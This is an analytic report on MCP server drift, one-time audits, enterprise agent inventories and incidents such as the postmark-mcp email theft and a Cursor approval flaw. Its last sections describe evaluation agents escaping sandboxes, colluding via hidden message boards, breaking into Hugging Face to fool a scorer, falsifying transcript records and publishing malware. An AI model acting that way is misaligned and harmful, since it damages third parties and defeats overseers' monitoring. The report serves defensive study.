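The registry has no field for tool definitions (names, descriptions and inputs), so none of the 72,606 version records contains one. If the payment company added an "issue refund" tool to its server, its registry entry might not change, and comparing registry versions would then not reveal the new tool. To detect it, someone has to request the tool list from the server.

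Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the tools directly in *MCPEvol-Bench*, using 9,273 versions of 515 servers from npm, a public library of software packages. Of the tools in the earliest versions, 32.5% had changed by the latest version and another 22.1% were gone, for a total of 54.6%. The time between the earliest and latest versions differs from server to server, so this is not a monthly rate. The servers averaged 18 versions each, so they were probably more active than most.

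The most common changes in these packages were reworded tool descriptions and new tools. Such changes can harm an agent's performance even without an attacker. When Liu and colleagues simulated them on 123 servers, GPT-5.4's task-completion score fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. Removing redundant tools had almost no effect, which is mildly encouraging for teams that harden agents by removing such tools.

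A tool's code can change while its definition stays the same. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, detect this by recording a tool's answers to test queries when someone approves it and repeating the queries later. They pinned the versions of 16 real servers and tested them eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven of 59 tools (12%) began to give different answers even though the version number had not changed, three of them after a reinstall. A different answer doesn't always mean the tool's code has changed, since a tool that reports current conditions should answer differently each week. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 23%, and it would be wider if tools on the same server tend to change together. Still, the result suggests that pinning versions reduces drift but doesn't eliminate it.

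Test queries can reveal a change only if they hit it. If an altered tool answers differently for a share φ of possible inputs, m random queries have this chance of revealing it:

1 − (1 − φ)^m

If a tool misbehaves on 30% of inputs (φ = 0.3), eight queries have a 94% chance of detecting it. In a live test with those values, Chen and colleagues distinguished the original tool from the altered copy in 93% of trials. If the tool misbehaves on one input in a thousand, the chance falls to 0.8%. A tool that answers correctly but also sends a copy of the data elsewhere would pass every time.

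There is less evidence on skills. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) covers software-engineering skills on ClawHub, where 969 skills had a single version and 12 had more than 20. One had 72 versions, but some long histories were repeated releases without real changes. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) traces 3,159 skills in 856 code repositories. Revised skills changed often, and most revisions altered a rule or procedure. Such an edit can change an agent's behaviour as much as new code.

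### Silent drift as a warning sign

Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for eight classes of weakness, using 31 text patterns. Among the 6,699 servers with several versions, those with silent drift had 2.96 times the odds of a serious finding (95% confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42). Odds are the number of servers with a finding divided by the number without, so 2.96 times the odds is less than 2.96 times the probability. For example, if 8% of the other servers had a serious finding, about 20% of the drifting ones would.

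The association does not prove that drift causes weaknesses. Kraishan thinks the simplest explanation is that immature development practices produce both. Size and age could also contribute. A larger program gives the patterns more places to match and its developers more reasons to publish new versions, each of which could include a silent change. An older program has had more time to accumulate both matches and versions. Size and age each raised the odds of a serious finding in Kraishan's separate analysis of what predicts one, but the figure of 2.96 adjusts for neither. A team can reasonably use drift to decide which servers to examine first, because registry data are free, but a server won't necessarily become safer just because its listing stops changing.

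Many of the findings were also wrong. To measure the scanner's precision, Kraishan checked 294 of them by hand, 42 from each of seven classes. The last column is the number of flagged servers multiplied by that precision.

| Weakness | Servers flagged | Precision | Expected real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network access without proper authentication | 1,373 | 0.71 | 981 |
| Dependency without a fixed version | 425 | 0.93 | 395 |
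| Fetching addresses without checking them | 191 | 0.71 | 136 |
| Injection of commands or code | 152 | 0.17 | 25 |
| Overly broad permissions | 127 | 0.24 | 30 |
| Careless handling of secrets | 99 | 0.38 | 38 |
| Passing on a caller's token | 98 | 0.79 | 77 |

Pooled precision was 0.56 with every class weighted equally, and about 0.68 with classes weighted by the number of servers flagged. The scanner did well on problems that a short piece of text can confirm, such as a missing version number, but badly on those where the danger depends on how the program later uses a value. One person judged every case and counted undecidable ones as false alarms, so the true precision may be somewhat higher.

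Repeating such a scan on unchanged code gives the same false alarms, so a weekly scan of this registry would wrongly report about 127 servers for command injection every week. A team that scans continuously needs to store each dismissed alarm with a fingerprint of the code that triggered it, and review it again only when that code changes. Kraishan suggests letting findings in the precise classes block a release automatically, and having software trace the data flow for findings in the imprecise classes before a person sees them.

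The scanner found no case of the eighth class, tool descriptions with hidden instructions for the model. Kraishan puts the upper limit for obvious cases at 0.03% of the 14,353 servers. But the scanner looks for these cases in tool definitions, which Kraishan recovered from only 4,238 repositories. The limit is about 0.09% of those repositories, and the scanner's patterns could miss disguised instructions.

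### Servers that vanish

Scanning source code can't show whether a server is running. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026), an independent researcher, looked for live MCP servers on the internet. Padilla collected candidate addresses from eleven sources, including certificate records, code hosts, MCP directories and internet-wide search engines, then used software to try to open an MCP session at each address. Four runs between 15 and 24 July 2026 confirmed 640 different servers.

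Padilla tested 414 of the servers with live requests and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities, each confirmed by hand. In one, a document-search tool passed the user's text straight into a database command. Of the 414 servers, 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth, though some of these required an API key or a fixed token. In the run of 21 July, 106 of 464 servers offered tools without requiring a credential.

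Padilla counted 193 of those 464 servers (41.6%) as gone by 24 July. A server counts as gone if the next run can't confirm it, so the figure doesn't separate removals from outages. Padilla lists restarts, laptops going offline and temporary test deployments among the likely causes. The software also doesn't confirm a server that responds with an authentication error, so a server could be counted as gone because its owner secured it.

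Padilla's counts suggest that the scan was unstable. Between 18 and 21 July, the number of candidate addresses rose by 13% while the number of confirmed servers more than tripled, from 140 to 464. It seems unlikely that so many servers started up in three days. If changes in the scan caused part of the rise, they may also have caused part of the fall three days later.

A longer series shows a much slower decline. Liu and colleagues checked 1,869 remote addresses from Smithery, a platform that hosts MCP servers, every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. That is a net loss of about 3% of the working servers per week, compared with 72% at Padilla's rate. The net figure doesn't count servers that failed and came back, so more than 3% may have failed in any one week. In most failures, something at the address still answered, with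 a "bad request" or "internal server error" response, so these look more like faults than removals.

Registry entries that disappear also tend to return. Bharti found that 885 entries vanished from at least one copy of the registry, but only 133 were still missing at the end. Almost all the returning entries had the same content as before. These findings cover listings rather than running servers, but they are another reason not to treat one failed check as a removal.

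The most dangerous servers may last longest. Of the 41 that Padilla rated critical on 21 July, nine (22%) were gone three days later, about half the rate for all servers. The sample is small, but the result fits Padilla's suggestion that such servers support real work rather than being short-lived experiments.

### How fast an audit ages

A simple model turns these rates into a lifetime for an audit. If a share p of the reviewed servers changes in each period, regardless of what happened before, the share that remains as reviewed after n periods is

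(1 − p)^n

For Padilla's servers, p is 0.416 and a period is three days. If that rate held, half the servers would be gone after 3.9 days and all but about two of the 464 after 30 days. These figures are extrapolated from one interval rather than measured. In Liu and colleagues' series, the number of working servers after eleven weeks was still 72% of the first week's number.

Bharti tested the same formula on registry entries. On a typical day, 1.47% of entries changed in some way. At that rate, the formula predicts that 35.8% will have changed after 30 days and 73.1% after 89. But when Bharti followed groups of entries, only 11.9% had changed after 30 days and 19.1% after 89. The 30-day result was between 11.4% and 12.3% in three separate periods. The 89-day result is weaker because it is based on the registry's early months.

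The formula fails because the same servers keep changing. Of 18,748 servers that Bharti observed at least ten times, 75% never changed, and the busiest 5% produced 61% of all changes. Suppose ten of 100 servers each have a 15% chance of changing on any day and the other 90 never change. The average daily rate is 1.5%, so the formula predicts 36 changed servers after 30 days, but at most ten can change. Whenever servers have steady but unequal rates, putting their average into the formula overstates how many will have changed. The half-life of 3.9 days is therefore probably too short, even if every missing server had really been removed.

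| Study | What counts as a change | Share affected | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bharti | Reworded registry description | 3.3% of entries | 30 days |
| Bharti | Any change to a registry entry | 11.9% of entries | 30 days |
| Chen and colleagues | Different answers to the same queries | 12% of 59 tools, with fixed versions | 11 weeks |
| Liu and colleagues | Tool altered or removed | 54.6% of original tools | First to latest version |
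| Kraishan | New description, package or address | 51.1% of servers with several versions | Up to 11 months |
| Padilla | Server not confirmed in the next run | 41.6% of 464 servers | 3 days |

The more servers an agent uses, the sooner at least one of them is likely to change. If an agent's servers were chosen at random from the registry and changed independently, the chance that none of their entries had changed after 30 days would be 78% for two servers and 28% for ten. Few of those changes would matter for security, but someone has to review each change to know whether it does.

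Since a few servers cause most of the changes, auditors could prioritize re-auditing the ones that changed most in the past. Bharti tested this by ranking servers on their early record and checking which ones changed later. Among servers known at the time of the ranking, the top 5% included 26% to 29% of those that later changed. The same top 5% included only 13% to 17% of all servers that later changed, because about half of those had arrived after the ranking.

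Bharti recommends storing a fingerprint of the reviewed text, re-checking an entry as soon as its fingerprint changes, and periodically re-checking the whole catalogue. For about 19,000 entries, re-checking those that change would take about 39 checks a day. Re-checking the whole catalogue would add about 2,700 checks a day if done weekly, or 630 if done monthly. These figures cover only registry descriptions. Tool lists must be compared separately, but a company with forty servers could easily do this every day.

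Frequent checks are useful only if they use current data. Bharti found that 747 of the 18,543 verdicts in the scanner's records referred to descriptions the registry no longer published. About half of these (379) had been out of date from the start, because the scanner had read an old copy of the registry. Bharti has not released these records, so outsiders can't check the count.

### Public servers and company agents

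Many public servers are not software that a company would use. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) collected 16,950 server entries from six marketplaces and kept only 8,060 as valid. The rest included placeholders, inactive copies of other projects and entries without working code. The median server in Kraishan's data had one star, which users of the code-hosting site GitHub give to show approval. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a study of tool descriptions on five public platforms, warns that its sample may not represent servers inside companies.

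It isn't clear which way this biases the results. A company that requires approval for changes and has few abandoned experiments should see less drift. But Liu and colleagues excluded servers that need an outside key from their simulated tests, and they say such servers are usually updated more often because companies maintain them. The retailer's refund server is one of these. Padilla's survey covers only servers reachable from the internet, not those that run on the user's own machine, which Padilla thinks may be the majority.

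None of these studies followed one organisation's agents over time or measured changes to an agent's permissions, credentials or underlying model. An organisation can collect these data by saving each agent's configuration, permissions and tool lists every day and counting how many differ from the approved record. It should count reworded descriptions separately from new tools and wider permissions, and servers that change every week separately from those that never change, because a single average would be misleading, as the registry average is.

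A small organisation would learn little about its rate of change in this way. The retailer's support agent uses two servers, so a month without changes gives 60 server-days of evidence, which is compatible with a rate of up to 5% per server per day. With so few servers, comparing the tool lists every day is easier than working out how often to compare them.

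## Surveys and vendor counts of unlisted agents

The evidence on how many companies keep track of their own agents, or check them more than once, comes from surveys in which people describe their own organisations and from counts that security vendors take from their customers' computers. Vendors publish or pay for most of these figures. Studies of public MCP servers can't show how common either practice is.

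### How often organisations review AI tools

The World Economic Forum, which published *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), sells no discovery software, although the consultancy Accenture helped produce the report. The Forum asked whether each respondent's organisation had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them". Of the respondents, 40% said their organisation reviews periodically, 24% said it reviews once, 29% said it has no process, and 7% didn't know. The first two groups make up the headline figure of 64%, up from 37% a year earlier. The Forum also says roughly one-third have no process, which could mean the 29% or the 36% that includes respondents who didn't know.

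"AI tools" here means AI products in general, not the functions that an agent calls. The online retailer could truthfully answer "periodically" because it reviews its chatbot supplier every year, even if nobody has looked at the support agent since launch. It is also unclear whether a periodic review before deployment means re-examining products already in use or only updating the checklist for new ones, in which case each product would still be audited only once.

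The World Economic Forum ran the survey from 25 August to 1 October 2025 and kept 804 qualified respondents from 92 countries, including 316 chief information security officers (CISOs) and 105 chief executives. The previous year's figure comes from the Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025), which had 321 qualified respondents. The Forum doesn't describe either group as a random sample. If both were random, the rise of 27 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 6 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But a different mix of respondents could account for part of the rise.

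The World Economic Forum calls the 40% "a clear sign of progress towards continuous assurance", but the evidence for this is thin. Only 37% of the earlier respondents had any assessment process, so at most 37% can have been reviewing periodically. The share doing so has therefore risen by at least 3 points, but a rise that small would be within the margin of error. The figures are much better evidence that more organisations now assess AI products than that more of them repeat the assessment.

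Many respondents were also reporting on their own work, since a CISO is often responsible for the review process. Their answers can't show how thorough a review is or whether it has ever stopped a deployment.

### One company's 18,000 agents

Counts from discovery software don't rely on companies' descriptions of themselves. *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) reports an example from CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on customers' laptops and servers. In August 2026, an unnamed Fortune 500 company turned on CrowdStrike's agent discovery and found 18,000 agents, although it had approved only 300. CrowdStrike's president opened a keynote with these figures while introducing Falcon Guardian, the product that includes the discovery feature.

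CrowdStrike's launch statement and blog post don't define what counts as one agent. Columbus names Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Cursor and Kiro as examples, all products that thousands of developers in a large company might install. The 18,000 are therefore probably installations, or combinations of user, device and product, rather than different agents. If CrowdStrike counts agents the way Microsoft does, a developer who uses two coding assistants on both a laptop and a desktop has four agents, and 4,500 such developers would account for all 18,000.

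Counts can differ greatly depending on whether they measure distinct applications or installations. Techzine's *CrowdStrike Falcon Update Makes the Endpoint the Hub for AI Security* reports that CrowdStrike's software had detected about 1,800 different AI applications on customers' devices and nearly 160 million installations of them.

It is just as unclear what the 300 approvals refer to. CrowdStrike lets customers permit or block agents by type (CrowdStrike, 2026), so one approval could cover thousands of installations. The 300 might also be individual licences or entries in an old register. Unless both numbers use the same unit, the ratio of 60 to 1 is meaningless. CrowdStrike, which produced the count, would not tell Columbus how many of the other 17,700 were shadow AI, so it hasn't claimed that all of them broke the customer's rules.

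The count could also be too low, because CrowdStrike found these agents on endpoints and lists discovery across cloud workloads as "coming soon". On the other hand, Columbus describes all 18,000 as active, but CrowdStrike (2026) says its inventory includes dormant agents as well as running ones.

Nobody outside the company and its customer appears to have checked the figures, and outsiders can't while the customer is unnamed. NAND Research's *CrowdStrike Falcon Guardian* (2026), by an analyst firm that has worked with many technology vendors, is generally favourable to the product but says wider adoption depends partly on whether tests by independent security teams confirm CrowdStrike's claims of effectiveness.

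Even if the count is accurate, it describes only one customer, which CrowdStrike selected for a product launch. A vendor with many customers can present the one with the largest gap, and companies that turn on discovery may already suspect a problem. The example shows that a large gap is possible, but not that it is typical.

Other counts are hard to reconcile with this one. *The State of Agentic AI & Automation*, from the automation software vendor Jitterbit, reports an average of 28 deployed agents per business, based on a survey of more than 1,500 IT decision-makers. Columbus writes that CrowdStrike told investors there are roughly 90 agents per employee, citing outside research it didn't identify. At that rate, a company with 18,000 agents would have 200 employees, far fewer than almost any Fortune 500 company. The three figures probably count different things. Jitterbit's respondents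 may have counted only the agents their company deliberately deployed, not every coding assistant on every laptop.

The meaning of "unlisted" may change too. In a CrowdStrike demonstration that Columbus describes, the software found an engineer's agent and registered it with the company's identity service without a human taking part. A customer that did this everywhere could cut its number of unlisted agents almost to zero in a day, although nobody would have reviewed the agents. The count would then no longer be a useful measure of how well the company controls them.

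### Inventories, owners and monitoring

Surveys disagree about how well companies know their agents. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) surveyed more than 300 CISOs and security executives. Fewer than half of the CISOs could confidently say where their agents were, what the agents could access or what they were authorised to do. Okta sells identity and access management software, so the finding suits its business, but respondents had little reason to understate what they knew.

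The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, reports that 82% of enterprises have unknown agents in their environments, although most respondents to the same survey claimed strong visibility into their agents. Both answers could be true if respondents were counting previously unknown agents that they had since found. Companies that never search for agents would have none of these to report. The 82% would then partly reflect how hard companies search, and a rise in the figure could mean that discovery had improved.

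Vendors sometimes commission the surveys that non-profits publish. Token Security, which sells identity security for agents, commissioned this survey. Zenity, which also sells agent security, commissioned the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), which reports that agents often exceed their intended permissions. A sponsor can influence the result through the choice of questions and headline, without falsifying anything.

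A survey by AvePoint, which sells data-governance software, let respondents say they didn't know. According to Security Buzz's *AvePoint Report Finds AI Adoption Outpacing Enterprise Oversight*, 21.1% couldn't determine whether employees were building agents with unapproved tools. For generative AI in general, the share who couldn't tell whether staff used unapproved tools rose from 6.3% in 2025 to 17.6% in 2026. Monitoring may have fallen behind, or respondents may have become more aware of its gaps. Surveys of shadow agents that count such respondents as "no" may understate the problem.

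Listing an agent is of limited use if nobody is responsible for it. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* describes a separate Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. The survey found that most organisations had agents in core systems, but that responsibility for how the agents log in and what they can reach was split between teams. The alliance's survey for Token Security found that many agents keep their permissions and credentials long after the agents are needed.

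Few companies seem to enforce limits automatically. In the Token Security survey, as reported by The Paypers, 38% of respondents require human approval when an agent exceeds its defined scope, 24% require a log entry and only 11% block the action automatically. VentureBeat, the news outlet that published Columbus's article, surveyed 116 enterprises in July 2026 and found that 18% isolated their highest-risk agents. VentureBeat doesn't sell security software, but its sample is small enough that, even if the sample were random, the true share could be from about 12% to 26%.

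### Shadow AI in IBM's breach studies

IBM's annual study covers actual breaches, but it too relies on what organisations report about themselves. The Ponemon Institute conducts the research, and IBM sponsors, analyses and publishes it. IBM (2026) covers 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) was the first in the series to examine shadow AI, so only two years can be compared. Most of the figures below come from ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), a detailed trade article on the 2026 study.

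| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security incidents involving shadow AI | 20% | 43% |
| Average cost of a breach involving shadow AI | $4.63 million | $5.39 million |
| Average cost of all breaches | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |
| Organisations with an AI governance policy in place | 37% | 32% |
| Regular audits for unapproved AI | 34% | 29% |

Shadow AI here means any AI that staff use without approval, including a chatbot into which someone pastes customer records, so the 43% doesn't measure shadow agents. A breach "involving" shadow AI also may not have been caused by it. As more employees use unapproved AI, more breached companies will have some of it, even if attackers got in another way. The study includes only breached companies, so it can't show whether shadow AI is more common among them than among other companies.

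The average cost of breaches involving shadow AI rose by 16%, but the average for all breaches rose by 12%, so most of the increase matches a general rise in costs. If the 43% is a share of all 602 breaches, the remaining breaches cost about $4.69 million on average, or $0.7 million less than those involving shadow AI. Shadow AI may not account for all of this substantial difference, because companies with a lot of it may also be larger, hold more data or have weaker security in other ways.

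The fall in regular audits from 34% to 29% is uncertain because the two figures may be shares of different groups. A GIXtools summary of the 2025 study gives the 34% as a share of organisations that already had an AI governance policy. Since 37% had one, only about 13% of all organisations would have had both a policy and regular audits. ComplexDiscovery treats the 29% as a share of all organisations in the 2026 study. If both descriptions are correct, regular audits may have become more common.

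Figures on monitoring can be misread in a similar way. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that 46% of organisations secure the non-human identities in their AI workflows, and that 36% of those organisations monitor the identities' behaviour, so only about 17% of all organisations do both.

ComplexDiscovery also lists limits that apply to every figure in the study. Ponemon chose the sample by judgement, favouring organisations with mature security programmes, and didn't test whether organisations that declined differed from those that took part. It estimated costs instead of taking them from financial records. Each year's study uses a different sample, so the fall from 37% to 32% doesn't show that any organisation abandoned its policy.

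### Does continuous practice reduce the cost of breaches?

No survey described here compares organisations that check their agents repeatedly with organisations that audit them once. The closest evidence is IBM's analysis of breach costs. ComplexDiscovery reports that breaches cost $201,165 more than the global average at companies with poor knowledge of how many applications they had and where. That figure covers applications in general, and IBM examined each factor separately, so the difference may partly reflect other weaknesses in the same companies.

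Automation is associated with a larger difference. Organisations that used AI and automation extensively in their security work had average breach costs of $4 million, compared with $5.93 million for those that used none. They also took 215 days to identify and contain breaches, rather than 280. IBM says that companies using these tools "cut" their costs, but the study doesn't control for the maturity of their security programmes. A company that can afford extensive automation probably also has more staff and better backups. Using automation in security work also isn't the same as repeatedly discovering and hardening agents.

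IBM studied only organisations that had suffered a breach, so its study can't show whether any practice makes breaches rarer. The average cost per breach can also be misleading. Suppose a company would normally suffer eight breaches costing $1 million each and two costing $10 million each, for an average of $2.8 million. If continuous checking prevents the eight small ones, the average rises to $10 million, although the total falls from $28 million to $20 million.

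Comparing the number of reported incidents has the opposite problem, because companies that look harder find more. If two companies each have ten incidents with shadow agents, and one detects eight while the other detects two, the more careful company appears to have four times as many. Many companies also tighten their checks after a breach, so a survey may find that companies that check often are more likely to have had incidents, even if the checks work.

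A company with many departments could run a fairer test by turning on the same discovery software everywhere, then choosing at random which departments start regular re-checking and hardening first. Serious incidents would probably be too rare to compare, but the company could count abandoned agents with working credentials and agents whose permissions exceed their approved record. It would have to judge both groups against the records from the start of the test, and have separate reviewers assess any later approvals, so that departments couldn't improve their results just by updating their paperwork.

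## Incidents that tested one-time approval and continuous oversight

Unlike surveys, incident reports show in order what somebody had approved, what changed afterwards, and how long it took anyone to notice. Most reports on AI agents so far come from security vendors or the companies responsible. Their timelines are more reliable than their claims about which defence would have worked, because nobody can rerun an incident with a different defence.

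### A mail server that turned malicious

postmark-mcp was an MCP server that agents could use to send email through a service called Postmark. As The Hacker News (2025) reported, its developer had copied Postmark's official library and published the copy on npm under the same name. The first 15 versions did what they promised. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, had one extra line of code, which sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an address the developer controlled.

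Koi, a security company that sells software for detecting such changes, found the line. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, Koi published its report on 25 September, eight days after the release. Koi says its software flagged the new version immediately but doesn't say on what date. When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm, but copies already installed kept forwarding mail.

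Koi describes a tool that developers had come to trust over many clean versions. But Cybersecurity Help reports in *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* that the package appeared on 15 September, only two days before the malicious version. If that date is right, developers had at most two days to build that trust, and a code review done in that time would have been out of date within two days.

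Koi guessed that 300 organisations were leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It started from 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that a fifth of them were in active use, each at a separate organisation. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports just over 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared. Neither download figure shows how many people ran the malicious version.

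A careful review before installation could have kept the package out. Paubox reported that Postmark said it had no connection with the package, so a reviewer who asked Postmark about the publisher would have had good reason to refuse it. Pinning the version at 1.0.15 would also have kept the extra line out.

Continuous checks that compare tool lists or send test queries would probably have missed the change, since version 1.0.16 altered nothing else, according to Koi. An automatic comparison of each new version's code with the previous version's would have shown the extra line, and the mail log would have shown the same unfamiliar address on every message.

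### Approvals that outlast what they covered

The code editor Cursor used to ask users to approve an MCP configuration only once. In versions up to 1.2.4, an attacker who could edit a shared project could wait for a colleague to approve a harmless configuration and then replace it with a malicious command. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government catalogue of software flaws, confirms that Cursor would run the new command without warning users or asking for approval again.

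Researchers at the security company Check Point reported the flaw to Cursor on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix 13 days later. Tenable, also a security company, says nobody exploited the flaw before its disclosure. The case is therefore evidence of a weakness in one-time approval but not of any harm from it. A customer's audit would probably have missed the weakness unless the auditors had thought to test a change to an approved file.

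Since the fix, any edit to the configuration, even an added space, triggers a new approval request, according to Cyber Security News. Approval is still given once, but it now applies only to that exact text. Users therefore have more requests to read. The fix also covers only the configuration. If a configuration names a package without specifying an exact version, the package can change while the configuration stays the same. A Cursor user who had connected postmark-mcp this way could have received version 1.0.16 without an approval request.

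Access can also remain active after whoever granted it has stopped paying attention to it. In August 2025, attackers stole tokens from Drift, a chat agent owned by the software company Salesloft. A stolen token generally works for anyone who holds it until it expires or someone revokes it, so even a thorough review of the agent gives little protection after a theft. An up-to-date inventory of tokens lets the team revoke unused ones before a theft and quickly replace the others after one.

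### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents ran in sandboxes, closed environments for untrusted software, and had no direct internet access. But they could install software packages from an internal store called Artifactory, and they found ways to reach the internet through it. They eventually ran code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

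OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days at its offices studying the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used an unauthorised message board in Artifactory. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

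OpenAI's own timeline contains several warnings, the earliest more than six weeks before the breach.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal team noticed an agent using a message board and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network, which set off an alert | On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
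| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory, which set off another alert | Responders found that agents had administrator access, rebuilt the store and blocked the known routes |
| 8 July | Reached the internet by a new route and started a new message board | No response until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No response until 19 July |
| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems, which set off an alert | Stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

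An audit of the design could have caught part of the problem by checking whether any isolated agent could write to a place that another could read. OpenAI had given many supposedly separate agents the same credential for Artifactory. The agents that left the first notes there in May didn't need to exploit a flaw, because the credential already let them write files that other agents could read.

Checking the test itself would also have helped. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, but agents that could find no legitimate solution often cheated. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they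 could fool it.

On 27 June, detection worked but the risk assessment failed, so a better scanner would not have solved the problem. The monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff who followed it up found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network. They still advised that the run could continue. According to OpenAI, more than a week later the leaders responsible for incident response weren't aware of the board or its importance.

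The repair of 5 and 6 July was re-checked too narrowly. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the routes that the agents had used, and three early attempts to get out through the rebuilt store failed. About 47 hours after the store came back online, agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw. To have a chance of finding the flaw first, OpenAI would have had to let agents attack the rebuilt store under close supervision before restarting the test.

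On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and left in Artifactory, and used it to make themselves administrators. The key still worked because OpenAI had not yet discovered the theft.

Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did. It announced an attack on 16 July, five days after the agents first extracted internal data. OpenAI discovered its connection to the breach on 20 July, after an alert about activity in its own network that was not part of the breach. Without that activity, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover the connection, although Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

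The outside investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI asked the researchers to examine, as Fortune (2026) reported. It excluded the earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the researchers' report, although they say they noted any removal that mattered to their conclusions. The account of the missed warnings in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI alone, but it is believable because it embarrasses the company. OpenAI's claims about the repairs deserve more caution.

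### What OpenAI changed

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal model that had driven most of the attack. It has since been restricting outbound connections from its research systems, moving high-risk agents into stronger sandboxes and developing tools that use its own models to test these defences regularly. It is also extending automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to training and testing. Staff now receive severe alerts at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

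OpenAI says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because Wijk and colleagues found that the agents wrote openly about cheating and showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. But OpenAI made the claim after studying this incident, and the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the breach, did not prevent it. The 30-minute rule may therefore be the more important change.

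Monitoring also depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some of the recorded actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both could be true if the monitors use logs separate from the transcripts. Other organisations would be safest recording an agent's actions somewhere the agent can't write to.

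Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI partly agrees. It is also changing how it trains models, because training had rewarded some of them for probing their surroundings and using tools in unintended ways.

### Anthropic's open test environments

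OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. In each, a Claude model had reached the internet from a test environment run by an outside partner, Irregular, and broken into a real organisation's systems. The instructions for each test said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open without either company knowing.

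Anthropic found all three incidents within two days of starting the search, but the earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months, since April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything either. The first search also missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

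US Representative Casar's office wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The dates support this criticism, since Anthropic started looking for incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

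Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The four incidents involved seven runs in all. If Anthropic had reviewed a random 10% of its runs (it doesn't give the real share), it would have had a 52% chance of including at least one of the seven. The chance would have been 10% for each of the three incidents that were confined to a single run.

A simple check before the tests, trying to open a web page from inside the environment, could have prevented all four incidents. Weekly reviews would not have helped if the reviewers had kept relying on the statement that there was no connection. But finding one environment isolated is little evidence that the next one is, so Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation.

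Anthropic also asks partners to let the model try to escape under supervision, to confirm that each task has a solution, and to monitor runs as they happen. Partners should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. A false claim gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, compared with eight days for postmark-mcp. By then 15 systems had run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get into the company's database.

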